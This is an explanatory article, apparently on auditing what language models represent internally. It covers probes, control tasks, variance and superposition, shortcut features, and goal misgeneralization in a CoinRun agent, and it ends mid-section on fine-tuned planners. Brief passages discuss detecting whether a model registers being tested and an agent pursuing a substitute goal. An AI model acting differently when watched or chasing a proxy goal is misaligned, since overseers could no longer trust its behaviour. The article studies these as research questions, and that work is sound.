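# What a deployed AI model's internal states make salient, and whether its world model can be audited

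## What does it mean for a feature of the world to be salient inside a model?

An AI language model, such as the one behind a chat assistant, is a large mathematical function that takes in text and computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. The intermediate numbers in this computation carry information about the situation behind the text, such as where the pieces stand in a game, what the user's native language probably is, or whether the conversation is a test. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks learn and how they produce their outputs, can recover a good deal of this information. They have more difficulty telling which parts of it affect what the model does, and still more telling whether the parts add up to a correct picture of the model's surroundings.

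Auditing a model's world model means trying to settle those two harder questions, which requires more precise terms than the field usually uses. "Salient", for example, can mean at least four things, and a feature can be salient in one sense but not another.

### Activations, features and superposition

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a list of numbers called an activation. A list of *d* numbers is also a point in *d*-dimensional space, which is why researchers talk about "directions" inside a model. In a large model, *d* is in the thousands.

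The most important of these lists is the residual stream, a running activation that every layer takes as its input and then adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, credit this view of the transformer to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream *h* after layer ℓ is

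h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here Attn(ℓ) is the output of the layer's attention module, which mostly moves information between token positions, and MLP(ℓ) is the output of a block that transforms the information at each position separately. The stream at any layer is therefore the encoding of the input plus everything the layers so far have added. In the earliest layers it holds little beyond the identity of the current token. After the last layer, one fixed matrix converts it into scores for the next token.

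A feature is a property of the input or the environment that the activations encode, though researchers define the term differently. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the third without committing to it. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be causally relevant to the model's behaviour as well as predictive of a concept. That suits their purpose, but an auditor needs to be able to say that a model encodes a feature without using it, which their definition rules out. The first definition above leaves open whether the model uses the features it encodes.

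Features are often directions in the space of a model's activations. The classic example is from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words. Subtracting "man" from the embedding of "king" and adding "woman" gives a result near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. Researchers measure how strongly a feature is active by projecting the activation onto its direction. Barez and colleagues treat this linear picture as an approximation that works in many settings, and they list a fair number of exceptions, including features that lie along curved surfaces.

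A model with four thousand dimensions can represent more than four thousand features by giving them directions that overlap a little. This is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* shows it in a small network with two dimensions and five features of unequal importance. When all the features are active most of the time, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the rest. When each feature is zero 80% of the time, the network represents four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon overlap by about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), so reading one feature also picks up almost a third of the value of any active neighbour. This interference does little harm because rare features are seldom active together.

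In higher dimensions the overlaps can be far smaller. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, note that language models have to represent more than fifty thousand tokens in a few thousand dimensions at most. They quote a lower bound of √((ν−m)/(m(ν−1))) on the largest overlap among ν directions in *m* dimensions, which is about 0.015 for fifty thousand directions in four thousand dimensions. They also found strong superposition in all four families of open models they examined. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large models as a hypothesis, partly because its best-known symptom, neurons that respond to several unrelated things, can arise in other ways.

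An auditor therefore cannot inspect a model by labeling its neurons one by one. The residual stream does not even have privileged axes to label. Auditors have to find the features, and the method they use affects which features look important.

### Four senses of "salient"

A feature is *present* if someone can decode it from the model's activations, usually with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained for the purpose. It is *prominent* if it accounts for a large share of the variation in the activations. It is *available* if the model can report it and apply it to new tasks. It is *used* in a particular behaviour if changing the feature inside the model, which researchers call an intervention, changes that behaviour.

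A made-up network with two features is enough to pull these apart. Let *a* and *b* be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the activation be

h = 3a·u + 0.5b·v

where *u* and *v* are perpendicular directions of length one. The network's output is the sign of the component along *v*, which is to say that it depends on *b* alone.

Both features are present, since a probe could read either one without error. The variance is 3² = 9 along *u* and 0.5² = 0.25 along *v*, so *a* accounts for 9/9.25 of the total, about 97%, and is far more prominent. But the output depends only on *b*, so deleting *a* from the activation doesn't change the output on any input. An auditor who sorted features by size might therefore dismiss *b* as residue even though it is the only feature that affects the output. Neither feature is available, because this network cannot report anything.

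Size is misleading here because a later layer can multiply a small component by a large weight. Whether a feature is used depends on the behaviour in question. If the model had a second output that depended on *a*, it would use *a* for that output. It also matters that *a* and *b* are independent. If *b* agreed with *a* 90% of the time, a probe that read only the direction *u* would get *b* right 90% of the time without reading the direction the output depends on.

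Trained networks show the same gaps, less cleanly. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) studied wav2vec2, a transformer that processes speech. A probe on the basic version identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. They then reconstructed the activations from a set of known features, leaving out one group of features at a time, and measured how much more of the variance went unexplained. Speaker identity contributed less than speech sounds did, even though the probe had identified it more accurately. In a version they had tuned to recognise speakers, speaker identity contributed more. The top layers encoded almost nothing else, yet a probe could still identify speech sounds there at a non-trivial rate. The ranking deserves some caution, since a feature group described in more detail has more chances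 to explain variance, but the gap in the tuned model's top layers is probably too wide for this to explain.

A model can also use information that probes can barely read from its activations, or carry readable information that it doesn't use. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid, which it did without error. They then copied activations from one image's run into another's. When the same shape appeared in an image with two shapes and an image with one, copying its middle-layer activation from the first run into the second changed the answer from one to two. Probes could read the count only weakly from those activations. In the final layers, probes could read the count from the shapes' activations with over 90% accuracy, but copying those activations had no effect on the answer.

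Anything that changes the answer must be encoded in some form, so the middle layers must have held some relevant information despite the weak probe scores. The activations probably held a rough signal about quantity, while the probe tested for an exact count. This fits the results for images with three or four shapes, where copying often raised the answer without restoring the right number. These results come from one small model on an artificial task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related result in language models, finding only weak overlap between the features a probe relies on most and the features the model's output is sensitive to.

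Availability is the newest of the four senses and has the least evidence behind it. The main evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models. It identifies a small set of internal representations that a model is disposed to put into words, and finds that the model also uses them in silent reasoning and across different tasks. When these representations were suppressed, the model could still parse its input and produce fluent text, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. So a model seems to use a good deal of information that it can't report, such as parts of speech. Asking it what it has noticed will miss this information even if it answers honestly.

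### Two meanings of "world model"

Researchers use the term "world model" for a model's picture of the world, which is more than a list of salient features. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), the term's meaning varies so much between fields that papers can report strong progress and still not be comparable. Two meanings matter for an audit, one concerning the state of the environment and the other how that state changes.

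Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the most careful account of the first. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. There is a real living room *W*; a camera α that turns the room into an image; a first stretch of network *f₁* that turns the image into activations *Z*; and a second stretch *f₂* that turns the activations into motor commands. Let *M* be the robot's position on a floor plan, and let φ be the function that takes the real room to that position. The activations contain the world model *M* if some function *g* recovers the position from them:

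φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

In words, going from the room to the floor plan through the camera and the network gives the same answer as going directly. The functions φ and *g* have to be simple (*g* could be linear, for example). Otherwise, a sufficiently elaborate *g* could compute the floor plan itself, and nearly any network would qualify.

Trivial cases still qualify, so Li and colleagues add three conditions. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could have computed it from the raw input. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of geography, so finding such a map inside a language model does not show that the model learned it. A world model is *emergent* if no simple function can compute it from the output either. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative has to encode that distinction, so its encoding is not emergent. A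 world model is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the network's output. The standard example is a network that had learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Fixing a single neuron at one value made the generated reviews positive, and fixing it at another made them negative. Li and colleagues also describe a case where the world model is not causal. The activations split into two parts, one containing the world model, and the rest of the network uses only the other. This has the same structure as the two-feature network, with a whole world model in place of *a*.

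Their last condition allows a world model to be *local*, meaning that it holds for only some inputs, because they suspect that general-purpose systems will have only local ones. But correct behaviour alone is not enough to count as having a world model. A program could play perfect tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, and they see no use in saying that it has a model of the game.

They deliberately leave out actions. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, actions are the whole point, and a world model is a predictor of the next state:

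sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) calls *s* the state and *f* the dynamics. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) describes how, in control, a planner can use such a predictor to compare candidate actions before carrying any of them out. The state need not copy the world in detail. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a model deciding whether a drawer will open can ignore the texture of the wood but must track the latch.

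The drawer also shows why encoding the state is a weaker achievement than encoding how the state changes. Suppose the drawer has three states (open, closed, closed and latched) and two possible actions (push, pull). That makes six combinations of state and action, each of which could in principle lead to any of the three states, so there are 3⁶ = 729 possible rules for how the drawer behaves. If a model sees the drawer through a camera and a researcher can decode the drawer's state perfectly from the model's activations, that result doesn't rule out any of the 729 rules. The model might always encode "latched" correctly without encoding that pulling a latched drawer fails.

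The gap narrows if the model never sees the drawer and receives only the starting position and a list of actions. It can then encode the current state correctly only by applying the right transitions or using a learned shortcut that agrees with them. But this is evidence only about the transitions in those histories, not about whether the model can work out the result of an action nobody took.

In the lecture *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) prefers to place world models on a scale rather than draw a sharp line, and illustrates the scale with models of the solar system. A printed map shows sizes and distances. A hand-cranked clockwork orrery also shows when the next eclipse will come. Only a full physical simulation can show what would happen if Jupiter and Mars changed places. Andreas places the language models of 2024 somewhere between the map and the orrery.

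### What an audit consists of

Auditing a world model means stating a claim about the model, choosing a reference to compare it with, gathering evidence, and reaching a verdict. Unlike in a demonstration, the verdict could have gone the other way. Barez and colleagues note a growing demand for interpretability claims that are falsifiable and reproducible, and much published work on what models "understand" would fail the test of falsifiability.

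An experiment that Andreas describes has all four parts. Small language models read instructions for pouring and mixing coloured liquids between beakers. The claim was that their activations encode what each beaker holds. The reference was the true contents after each step, along with a baseline of 63%, the score from assuming that the contents never change. The evidence was a linear probe that recovered the right contents about 75% of the time. The verdict modestly favours the claim, which would have failed if the probe had scored only 63%. Later work weakened that support by showing that a record of which beakers the text had emptied comes close to the probe's accuracy.

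Without the 63%, the result would have looked much stronger than it was. Anyone making a claim also has to specify which sense of "salient" or "world model" they mean, because evidence for one sense does not support another. "The model registers that it is being tested" could mean that a probe can detect the fact, that the model would mention it if asked, or that the model would behave differently without that information. Which of these an auditor can check depends partly on access, which ranges from a model's outputs alone to all of its internal numbers.

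The reference is often the weakest part. Nobody has a complete record of the world in which a deployed assistant operates, as they would for the board in a game or the contents of a simulated beaker. Li and colleagues accept that φ, the function from the real world to the simplified picture, may then be only the judgement of human labellers. When the labellers disagree or misread the situation, a mismatch between their labels and the model's activations does not show which is wrong.

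## Why do some features dominate a model's internal states?

Experiments on trained networks show that a feature can stand out in a model's activations because the model relies on it, but also because it is easy to compute, common in the training data, or learned early. An auditor without a complete record of the model's surroundings cannot check its activations against a list, but could start with the features that stand out most and work down. That approach makes sense if those features stand out because the model relies on them.

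### What training favours

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors in predicting some target, such as the next token or the label of an image, so it strengthens features that help predict that target. It puts little pressure on the network to keep distinctions that don't help. For example, a model trained only to predict legal moves in a game may represent two positions the same way if they allow the same moves.

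How much a network relies on a feature depends on how easily it can extract the feature from its input, as well as on how well the feature predicts the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) studied these two factors separately. It calls ease of extraction "availability", which here has nothing to do with whether a model can report the feature. Each artificial input combined a core feature, which gave the right label 90% of the time, with a less reliable shortcut feature whose size could be varied. When the shortcut was 64 times larger than the core feature and right 85% of the time, networks relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would. Linear networks showed little of this bias, but adding one nonlinear layer was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more. The two factors are also hard to separate in practice.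 Using its own measure of availability, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that shortcuts scored higher when they agreed with the label more often.

Networks also tend to learn easy features first. According to *Position* (2026), an argument for studying how models develop during training, image classifiers pick up differences between class averages before correlations, and language models learn very early how common each word is. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) explains how such an order arises in a two-layer linear network, where the mathematics is simple. Gradient descent from small initial weights learns the components of the task one by one. Each takes a time proportional to 1/*s*, where *s* is the component's strength (its singular value), so a component half as strong takes twice as long. But the order depends on the training method. Spectral gradient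 descent, an idealised version of the Muon optimiser, does not build up the solution one component at a time.

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several technical definitions of "simple" that are not equivalent. *Position* raises the possibility that networks learn whatever occurs most often, with no preference for simplicity itself. The most common patterns in nature, or in the data people collect, may just happen to be simple.

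Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a formula for the trade-off between simplicity and predictive value. They treat learning as a form of compression, in which a network trained on *N* examples ends up with the predictor *p* that minimises

L(p) + N · D(p)

Here L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed per label when using *p* instead of the true probabilities. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 extra bits per label, while a more accurate rule takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.1. The totals are equal when N = 900/0.4 = 2,250, and the more accurate rule has the smaller total only when N is larger than that.

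In tests on images of handwritten digits, where colour served as the shortcut, networks moved between features in the order the theory predicts. But more data isn't always better. Some images carried watermarks specific to their source, and the theory predicts that a network with enough data will eventually memorise them. It may then fail on images from a new source.

### Equal roles, unequal variance

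All of this concerns which features a network comes to rely on. A separate question is whether a network that relies on two features equally also represents them equally strongly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, designed an experiment to find out. They gave a small network 32 binary inputs and trained it to produce two outputs:

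easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The easy output repeated one input. The hard output indicated whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, and knowing any three of the four doesn't help predict it. The remaining 27 inputs were noise. The two features were statistically independent, each had its own output, and the trained network got both right on held-out examples, so they played equivalent roles in the last layer before the outputs.

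To measure how strongly the network represented a feature, the researchers calculated the share of the variance in that layer that the feature explained:

R² = 1 − E‖W f − φ‖² / E‖φ‖²

In this formula, φ is the activation minus its average, *f* is the feature's value, and W (now a matrix, not an input) is the linear map that best predicts the activation from the feature. A probe instead predicts the feature from the activation.

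In a follow-up paper, *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered that feature, especially while the network was improving on the hard one.

The 5% affected the network's answers. When Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along the hard feature's direction, they could flip all of the network's answers about that feature without changing its answers about the easy one. They could also do the reverse. Flipping the hard feature took a smaller shift, as one would expect if its two values lie closer together.

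Learning order explains some of the gap, since training the network on the hard feature first narrowed it but did not close it. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, it can work out whether exactly one of X and Y is true as "either but not both", or as "X without Y, or Y without X", and these methods leave different intermediate patterns in the activations. A regression on the final answer misses much of that activity. The gap disappeared when the researchers counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs and also trained the hard feature first.

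Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half, even though the network computed both perfectly. In transformers, features the model had to output earlier in a sequence generally explained more variance.

These tendencies have exceptions. In one set of image experiments, residual networks (a common type of image model) represented shape most strongly, although they learned colour first. Small networks trained with the popular Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training, slightly favoured the hard feature. So an auditor can't just apply a standard correction to the variance figures. The corrections that worked in the small network required retraining it and knowing in advance which features it computed.

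### What a ranking by variance leaves out

Principal component analysis is the most direct way to rank by variance, because it finds the directions along which activations vary most. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two components of a network's activations, its accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature didn't rise above chance until they kept at least four. Training on more easy features pushed the hard one into lower-ranked components. Comparisons between models are also misleading, because a network that computes both features looks very similar to one that computes only the easy feature and very different from one that computes only the hard feature.

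The problem may extend to sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Training minimises squared reconstruction error, and missing a high-variance feature increases that error more than missing a low-variance one. Lampinen and colleagues present this as a likely consequence of their results but did not test it.

Evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) found that two of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2, a small older model, captured 90% of the variance in the residual stream after an early layer. Salfati then kept only the highest-variance directions in the middle layers and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model chooses between.

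| Directions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| all 768 | 100% | 47 |

Even the last 0.1% of the variance mattered a lot. Salfati removed only the other directions, and errors may have built up over several layers, so the experiment does not show that the high-variance directions are unimportant. The proposed explanation is also doubtful. Salfati defines a direction's importance as its variance times the output's sensitivity to it, but reports that sensitivity is about the same in every direction. Importance should then be as concentrated as variance.

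*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied a task in which a language model has to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. The ten largest sparse autoencoder features explained 84% of the variance at the relevant position, while the fifteen features that carried information about the names together explained only 30.7%. Much of the remaining variance presumably reflected other things about the text.

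Testing features by intervention helps, but researchers must first find the features. Lampinen and colleagues point out that they usually do this with methods such as regression or clustering, which have the same bias. They recommend characterising a system's behaviour as fully as possible, so that behaviour the known features can't explain shows that something is missing. This would be easy for the network with two outputs but a very large undertaking for a chat assistant.

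### Graffiti on freight cars

Shortcut learning occurs when a network relies on a feature that predicts the label in its training data but isn't what the label means. In ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, freight cars often have graffiti on them. A classifier can therefore improve its score by treating graffiti as evidence of a freight car.

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues found this shortcut in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer and estimated which features in each layer contributed most to the "freight car" score. Near the end of the network, a freight-car feature drew mainly on three features that responded to graffiti, containers and wheels.

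They then switched off the graffiti feature and shortcuts in six other classes, such as bird feeders for hummingbirds and eucalyptus for koalas. To test the change, they compared real examples of each class with images that contained only the shortcut. The model scored the shortcut image higher in about 14.6% of these pairs before the change and 9.6% after it. An existing method that analyses all of a class's training images did slightly better, at 8.3%. Switching off the features lowered overall ImageNet accuracy only from 84.9% to 84.8%.

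This is good evidence that the model was using those features and, encouragingly, a feature found in a single image mattered across its class. But the researchers chose classes in which earlier work had already reported shortcuts, and they picked out the shortcut features by hand. The activations don't show that graffiti is a worse reason than wheels for calling something a freight car, because judging that requires knowing what a freight car is.

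*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes a method that discards image patches to find the ones that most influence the prediction, without needing a dictionary of features. An auditor can then check whether those patches fall on the object or on something incidental.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Shortcuts can also affect what a system pursues. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so nothing distinguished getting the coin from going right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin.

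The agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and adding a coin to the picture made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The two parts of the agent had learned different substitutes for the coin, so an auditor who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have mispredicted the agent's behaviour.

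Behaviour alone could have been misleading too. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study, a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. Even an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it on the way to the end, so the standard agent's figure alone might be mistaken for partial success.

The network could have learned about coins. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that scattering coins over the last 20% of each level in training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

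*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few training levels that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute will not always be enough to rule out the substitute. Suppose total reward in a level ranges from 0 to 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour in only a fraction α of the training levels. An agent that pursues the substitute loses at most α on average. If training stops once the agent's average score is within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, training can end with an agent that still pursues the substitute.

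Their solution is to keep training the agent on levels where its regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, is greatest. For an agent that ignores the coin, those are the levels where the coin has moved. In their maze experiments, this made agents more robust, though it did not always work. The method also requires access to such levels and a correct reward signal in them.

Critics can learn more than a single crude cue. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) tested the critic of an agent trained for ten billion steps on Crafter, a survival game, by changing one part of the agent's observation at a time. How much the critic valued a visible diamond depended on whether the agent had the iron pickaxe needed to mine it, and how much it valued water depended on how much the agent had drunk. Crafter probably has no single cue that can stand in for all of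 these, unlike CoinRun, where the end wall could.

### Do models ignore complex features?

When simple features dominate a model, it sometimes ignores the complex ones. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, who joined pictures of handwritten digits to pictures of vehicles. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. Every network they trained relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the vehicle made no difference. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work showing a similar effect in transformers, whose bias towards simple rules can be strong enough to stop them learning from some noisy data sets.

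In the vehicle experiment, though, the simple feature could replace the complex one. The inference fails when a network needs both features, as in the network with two outputs, which used the hard feature without error even though it accounted for 5% of the variance. Even when a simple feature could replace a complex one, networks don't always rely on the simple one alone. The vision transformer used wheels as well as graffiti, and *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* found networks that used the vehicles. A language model has to predict text of nearly every kind, so it probably has many complex features that no simple one could replace.

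Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, studied a more realistic case, extracting 10,000 features from an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They scored each feature's complexity by how poorly linear probes could read it, on average, across the network's layers. Simple features, such as colours and lines, emerged earlier in training and tended to matter more to the model's decisions. But important features also became readable at earlier layers as training went on, so some features may be simple, by this measure, because they are important.

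A model may also use a feature that seems to be missing altogether. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. A system that worked this way could use a feature at every step while an ordinary probe found no trace of it. Such computation is too slow for many practical purposes, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such constraints may push trained networks towards more readable formats.

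## What does a probe show about what a model knows?

A probe tests whether a model's activations contain a feature, even one that explains little of their variance. Researchers have used probes to read the positions of game pieces, the locations of cities and the legality of planned actions from language models, and have often presented the results as evidence of a world model. But a probe is itself trained on labelled examples, so a high score might mean that the activations contain the feature, or that the probe learned to compute it from something simpler.

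### The procedure

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta. Those models are much less capable than today's, but the procedure has hardly changed.

To train a probe, researchers first choose a property and collect labelled examples. Gurnee and Tegmark gathered 39,585 place names with their latitudes and longitudes, and 37,539 historical figures with the years they died. They also collected places in the United States and New York City, works of art and entertainment, and news headlines. They ran each name through the model and saved the residual stream at the name's last token in every layer. For *n* names and a residual stream with *d* dimensions, each layer gives a table *A* with *n* rows and *d* columns. The correct answers form a second table, *Y*.

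The probe is the set of weights *W* that best turns *A* into *Y*:

Ŵ = argmin ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for a probe with thousands of weights to fit noise. λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the property is a category rather than a number, researchers usually fit a logistic regression, which outputs a probability for each category.

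Gurnee and Tegmark then tested the probe on names it had not seen. They scored it by R², here the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0. (In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, R² was a share of the variation in the activations.)

Repeating this at each layer shows where the property becomes readable. In Llama-2, R² rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. In the largest model, 60% of the way through the layers, R² was 0.911 for places worldwide, 0.835 for years of death and only 0.359 for places in New York City, many of them obscure. A more flexible, nonlinear probe did little better.

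### What would the probe have scored anyway?

A score needs something to compare it with. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on random labels. They were studying whether ELMo, an early language model, encoded parts of speech. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar is no help with such a task. A probe can do well on new sentences only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. They defined

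selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a probe reads from a model's activations whether a door in a story is locked, and is right in 96% of held-out cases, compared with 50% for guessing. If the same kind of probe also reaches 92% on random labels, its selectivity is 4 points. The probe could have scored nearly as well by memorising a label for each door, so the 96% is weak evidence about what the model knows. If it reaches only 55% on random labels, its selectivity is 41 points, and memorisation is a poor explanation of the 96%.

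Hewitt and Liang found both situations in the same activations. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on random tags, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The hidden layer added only 0.1 points on parts of speech but over 20 on random tags, which is a good reason to start with linear probes.

The control can also change which layer looks best. A probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer is closer to the input words, so a probe there may rely more on the identity of each word.

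Random labels are an imperfect test of a probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) examined a probe that works by prompting the model and found that it scored 74.48% on random tags, even though other tests suggested it was very selective. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone, since the activations may supply much of what the task needs.

The control also has to match the shortcut it is meant to rule out. The shortcut that worried Hewitt and Liang was word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning would work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control shuffled the real labels among states at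 the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of models that track a changing state, the control exchanged whole sequences of labels between examples. Control probes for parity stayed at 50%, while the real ones reached nearly 100%.

A second kind of control replaces the trained network with an untrained one. Hewitt and Liang put a network with random weights on top of ELMo's word embeddings, and a linear probe on its output still got 96.3% of parts of speech right. Evidently, a probe can reach most of its accuracy on ELMo without using anything ELMo learned about context.

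The third control is a probe on the raw input. Li and colleagues count a world model as "learned" only if no equally simple function could have read the property directly from the input, and this probe checks that condition. Even for Othello-GPT, a model trained on the moves of a board game, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions that probes on random projections of the moves showed weak board structure.

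### Maps and timelines

Gurnee and Tegmark recognized another possible explanation for their map. Suppose a model has a separate feature for each country but no representation of space. A probe can still learn to add up those features, each multiplied by its country's latitude, and so place every city near the middle of the right country. The probe would then have learned the geography from its training labels rather than from the model.

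To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing scores 0.5. In the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model had learned spatial features, and noted that a hierarchy of regional features could produce the same result.

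They did not compare the model with its raw input, but *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) did, using the same places and people. The simplest comparison was with static word vectors, which summarise which other words tend to appear near each word in a large body of text and are the same in every context. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and trained the same kind of probe on the averages.

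| What the probe received | Latitude (R²) | Longitude (R²) | Year of death (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static word vectors (GloVe) | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2-7B's input embeddings, averaged over the name | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B's activations at a selected layer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Only the true country or century | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

So more than half of the headline R² was available before the model had done anything. The model added a good deal, but a high R² on these data does not require a map. The last row shows that always guessing the average position of the right country gives a higher R² than Llama-2. When Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that country or century could predict, R² fell to 0.01 or less.

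Some of the gap between word vectors and the model came from knowing which place or person a name refers to. With static vectors for specific Wikipedia entries, the probe matched Llama-2 on years of death and reached 0.79 on coordinates. That comparison favours the static vectors because each one already belongs to a known place or person, while the model has to infer which one the name refers to.

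The country explanation is also incomplete. After Barenholtz removed country information, a new probe could still partly order places within their countries, with correlations of about 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Llama-2 apparently encodes some finer geography, though this adds almost nothing to a worldwide R². Predictions from Llama-2 were also much more accurate than those from the Wikipedia vectors, with a median error of 758 km against 2,448 km.

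Probes trained without a whole continent predicted its coordinates worse than the average would have, for every set of vectors and activations. This is a harsher test than leaving out one country, whose neighbours stay in the training data. A probe trained without the Americas has to extrapolate to longitudes outside its training data, so the failure does not prove that the model has no map, but it does remove the best evidence that the probe was reading one.

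Barenholtz found similar problems with less map-like properties. Researchers studying emotions in language models have used stories that never name the emotion, to ensure that a probe isn't just detecting the word. But a story about grief still uses other words associated with grief, and averaged word vectors matched such stories to the right one of twelve emotions 41–51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing.

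The raw-input control matters most when the answer is in the prompt. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models represent space linearly. Suppose a researcher tests such a claim with a prompt stating that a cup is behind a box. A probe that only counted the words in the prompt could identify the relation, so even if a probe trained on the model's activations scored perfectly, that would not show that the model had worked out anything about the scene.

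### Planners that encode more than their probabilities show

A probe gives stronger evidence of what a model knows when the property is not in the prompt and the model has to work it out. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, studied two such settings. In Blocksworld, a robot arm moves blocks one at a time to build a given stack. The arm can pick up a block only if it is holding nothing and the block has nothing on top. In Logistics, airplanes carry packages between cities. The complete rules of both are available, so the researchers could label every possible action as valid or invalid.

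They fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, to write out a whole plan from a starting state and a goal. They trained some copies of the model on optimal plans, others on random walks (sequences of valid actions chosen at random), and a third group on random walks that never returned to an earlier state. Nearly all of the plans the models wrote for new problems of the same size were valid and reached the goal.

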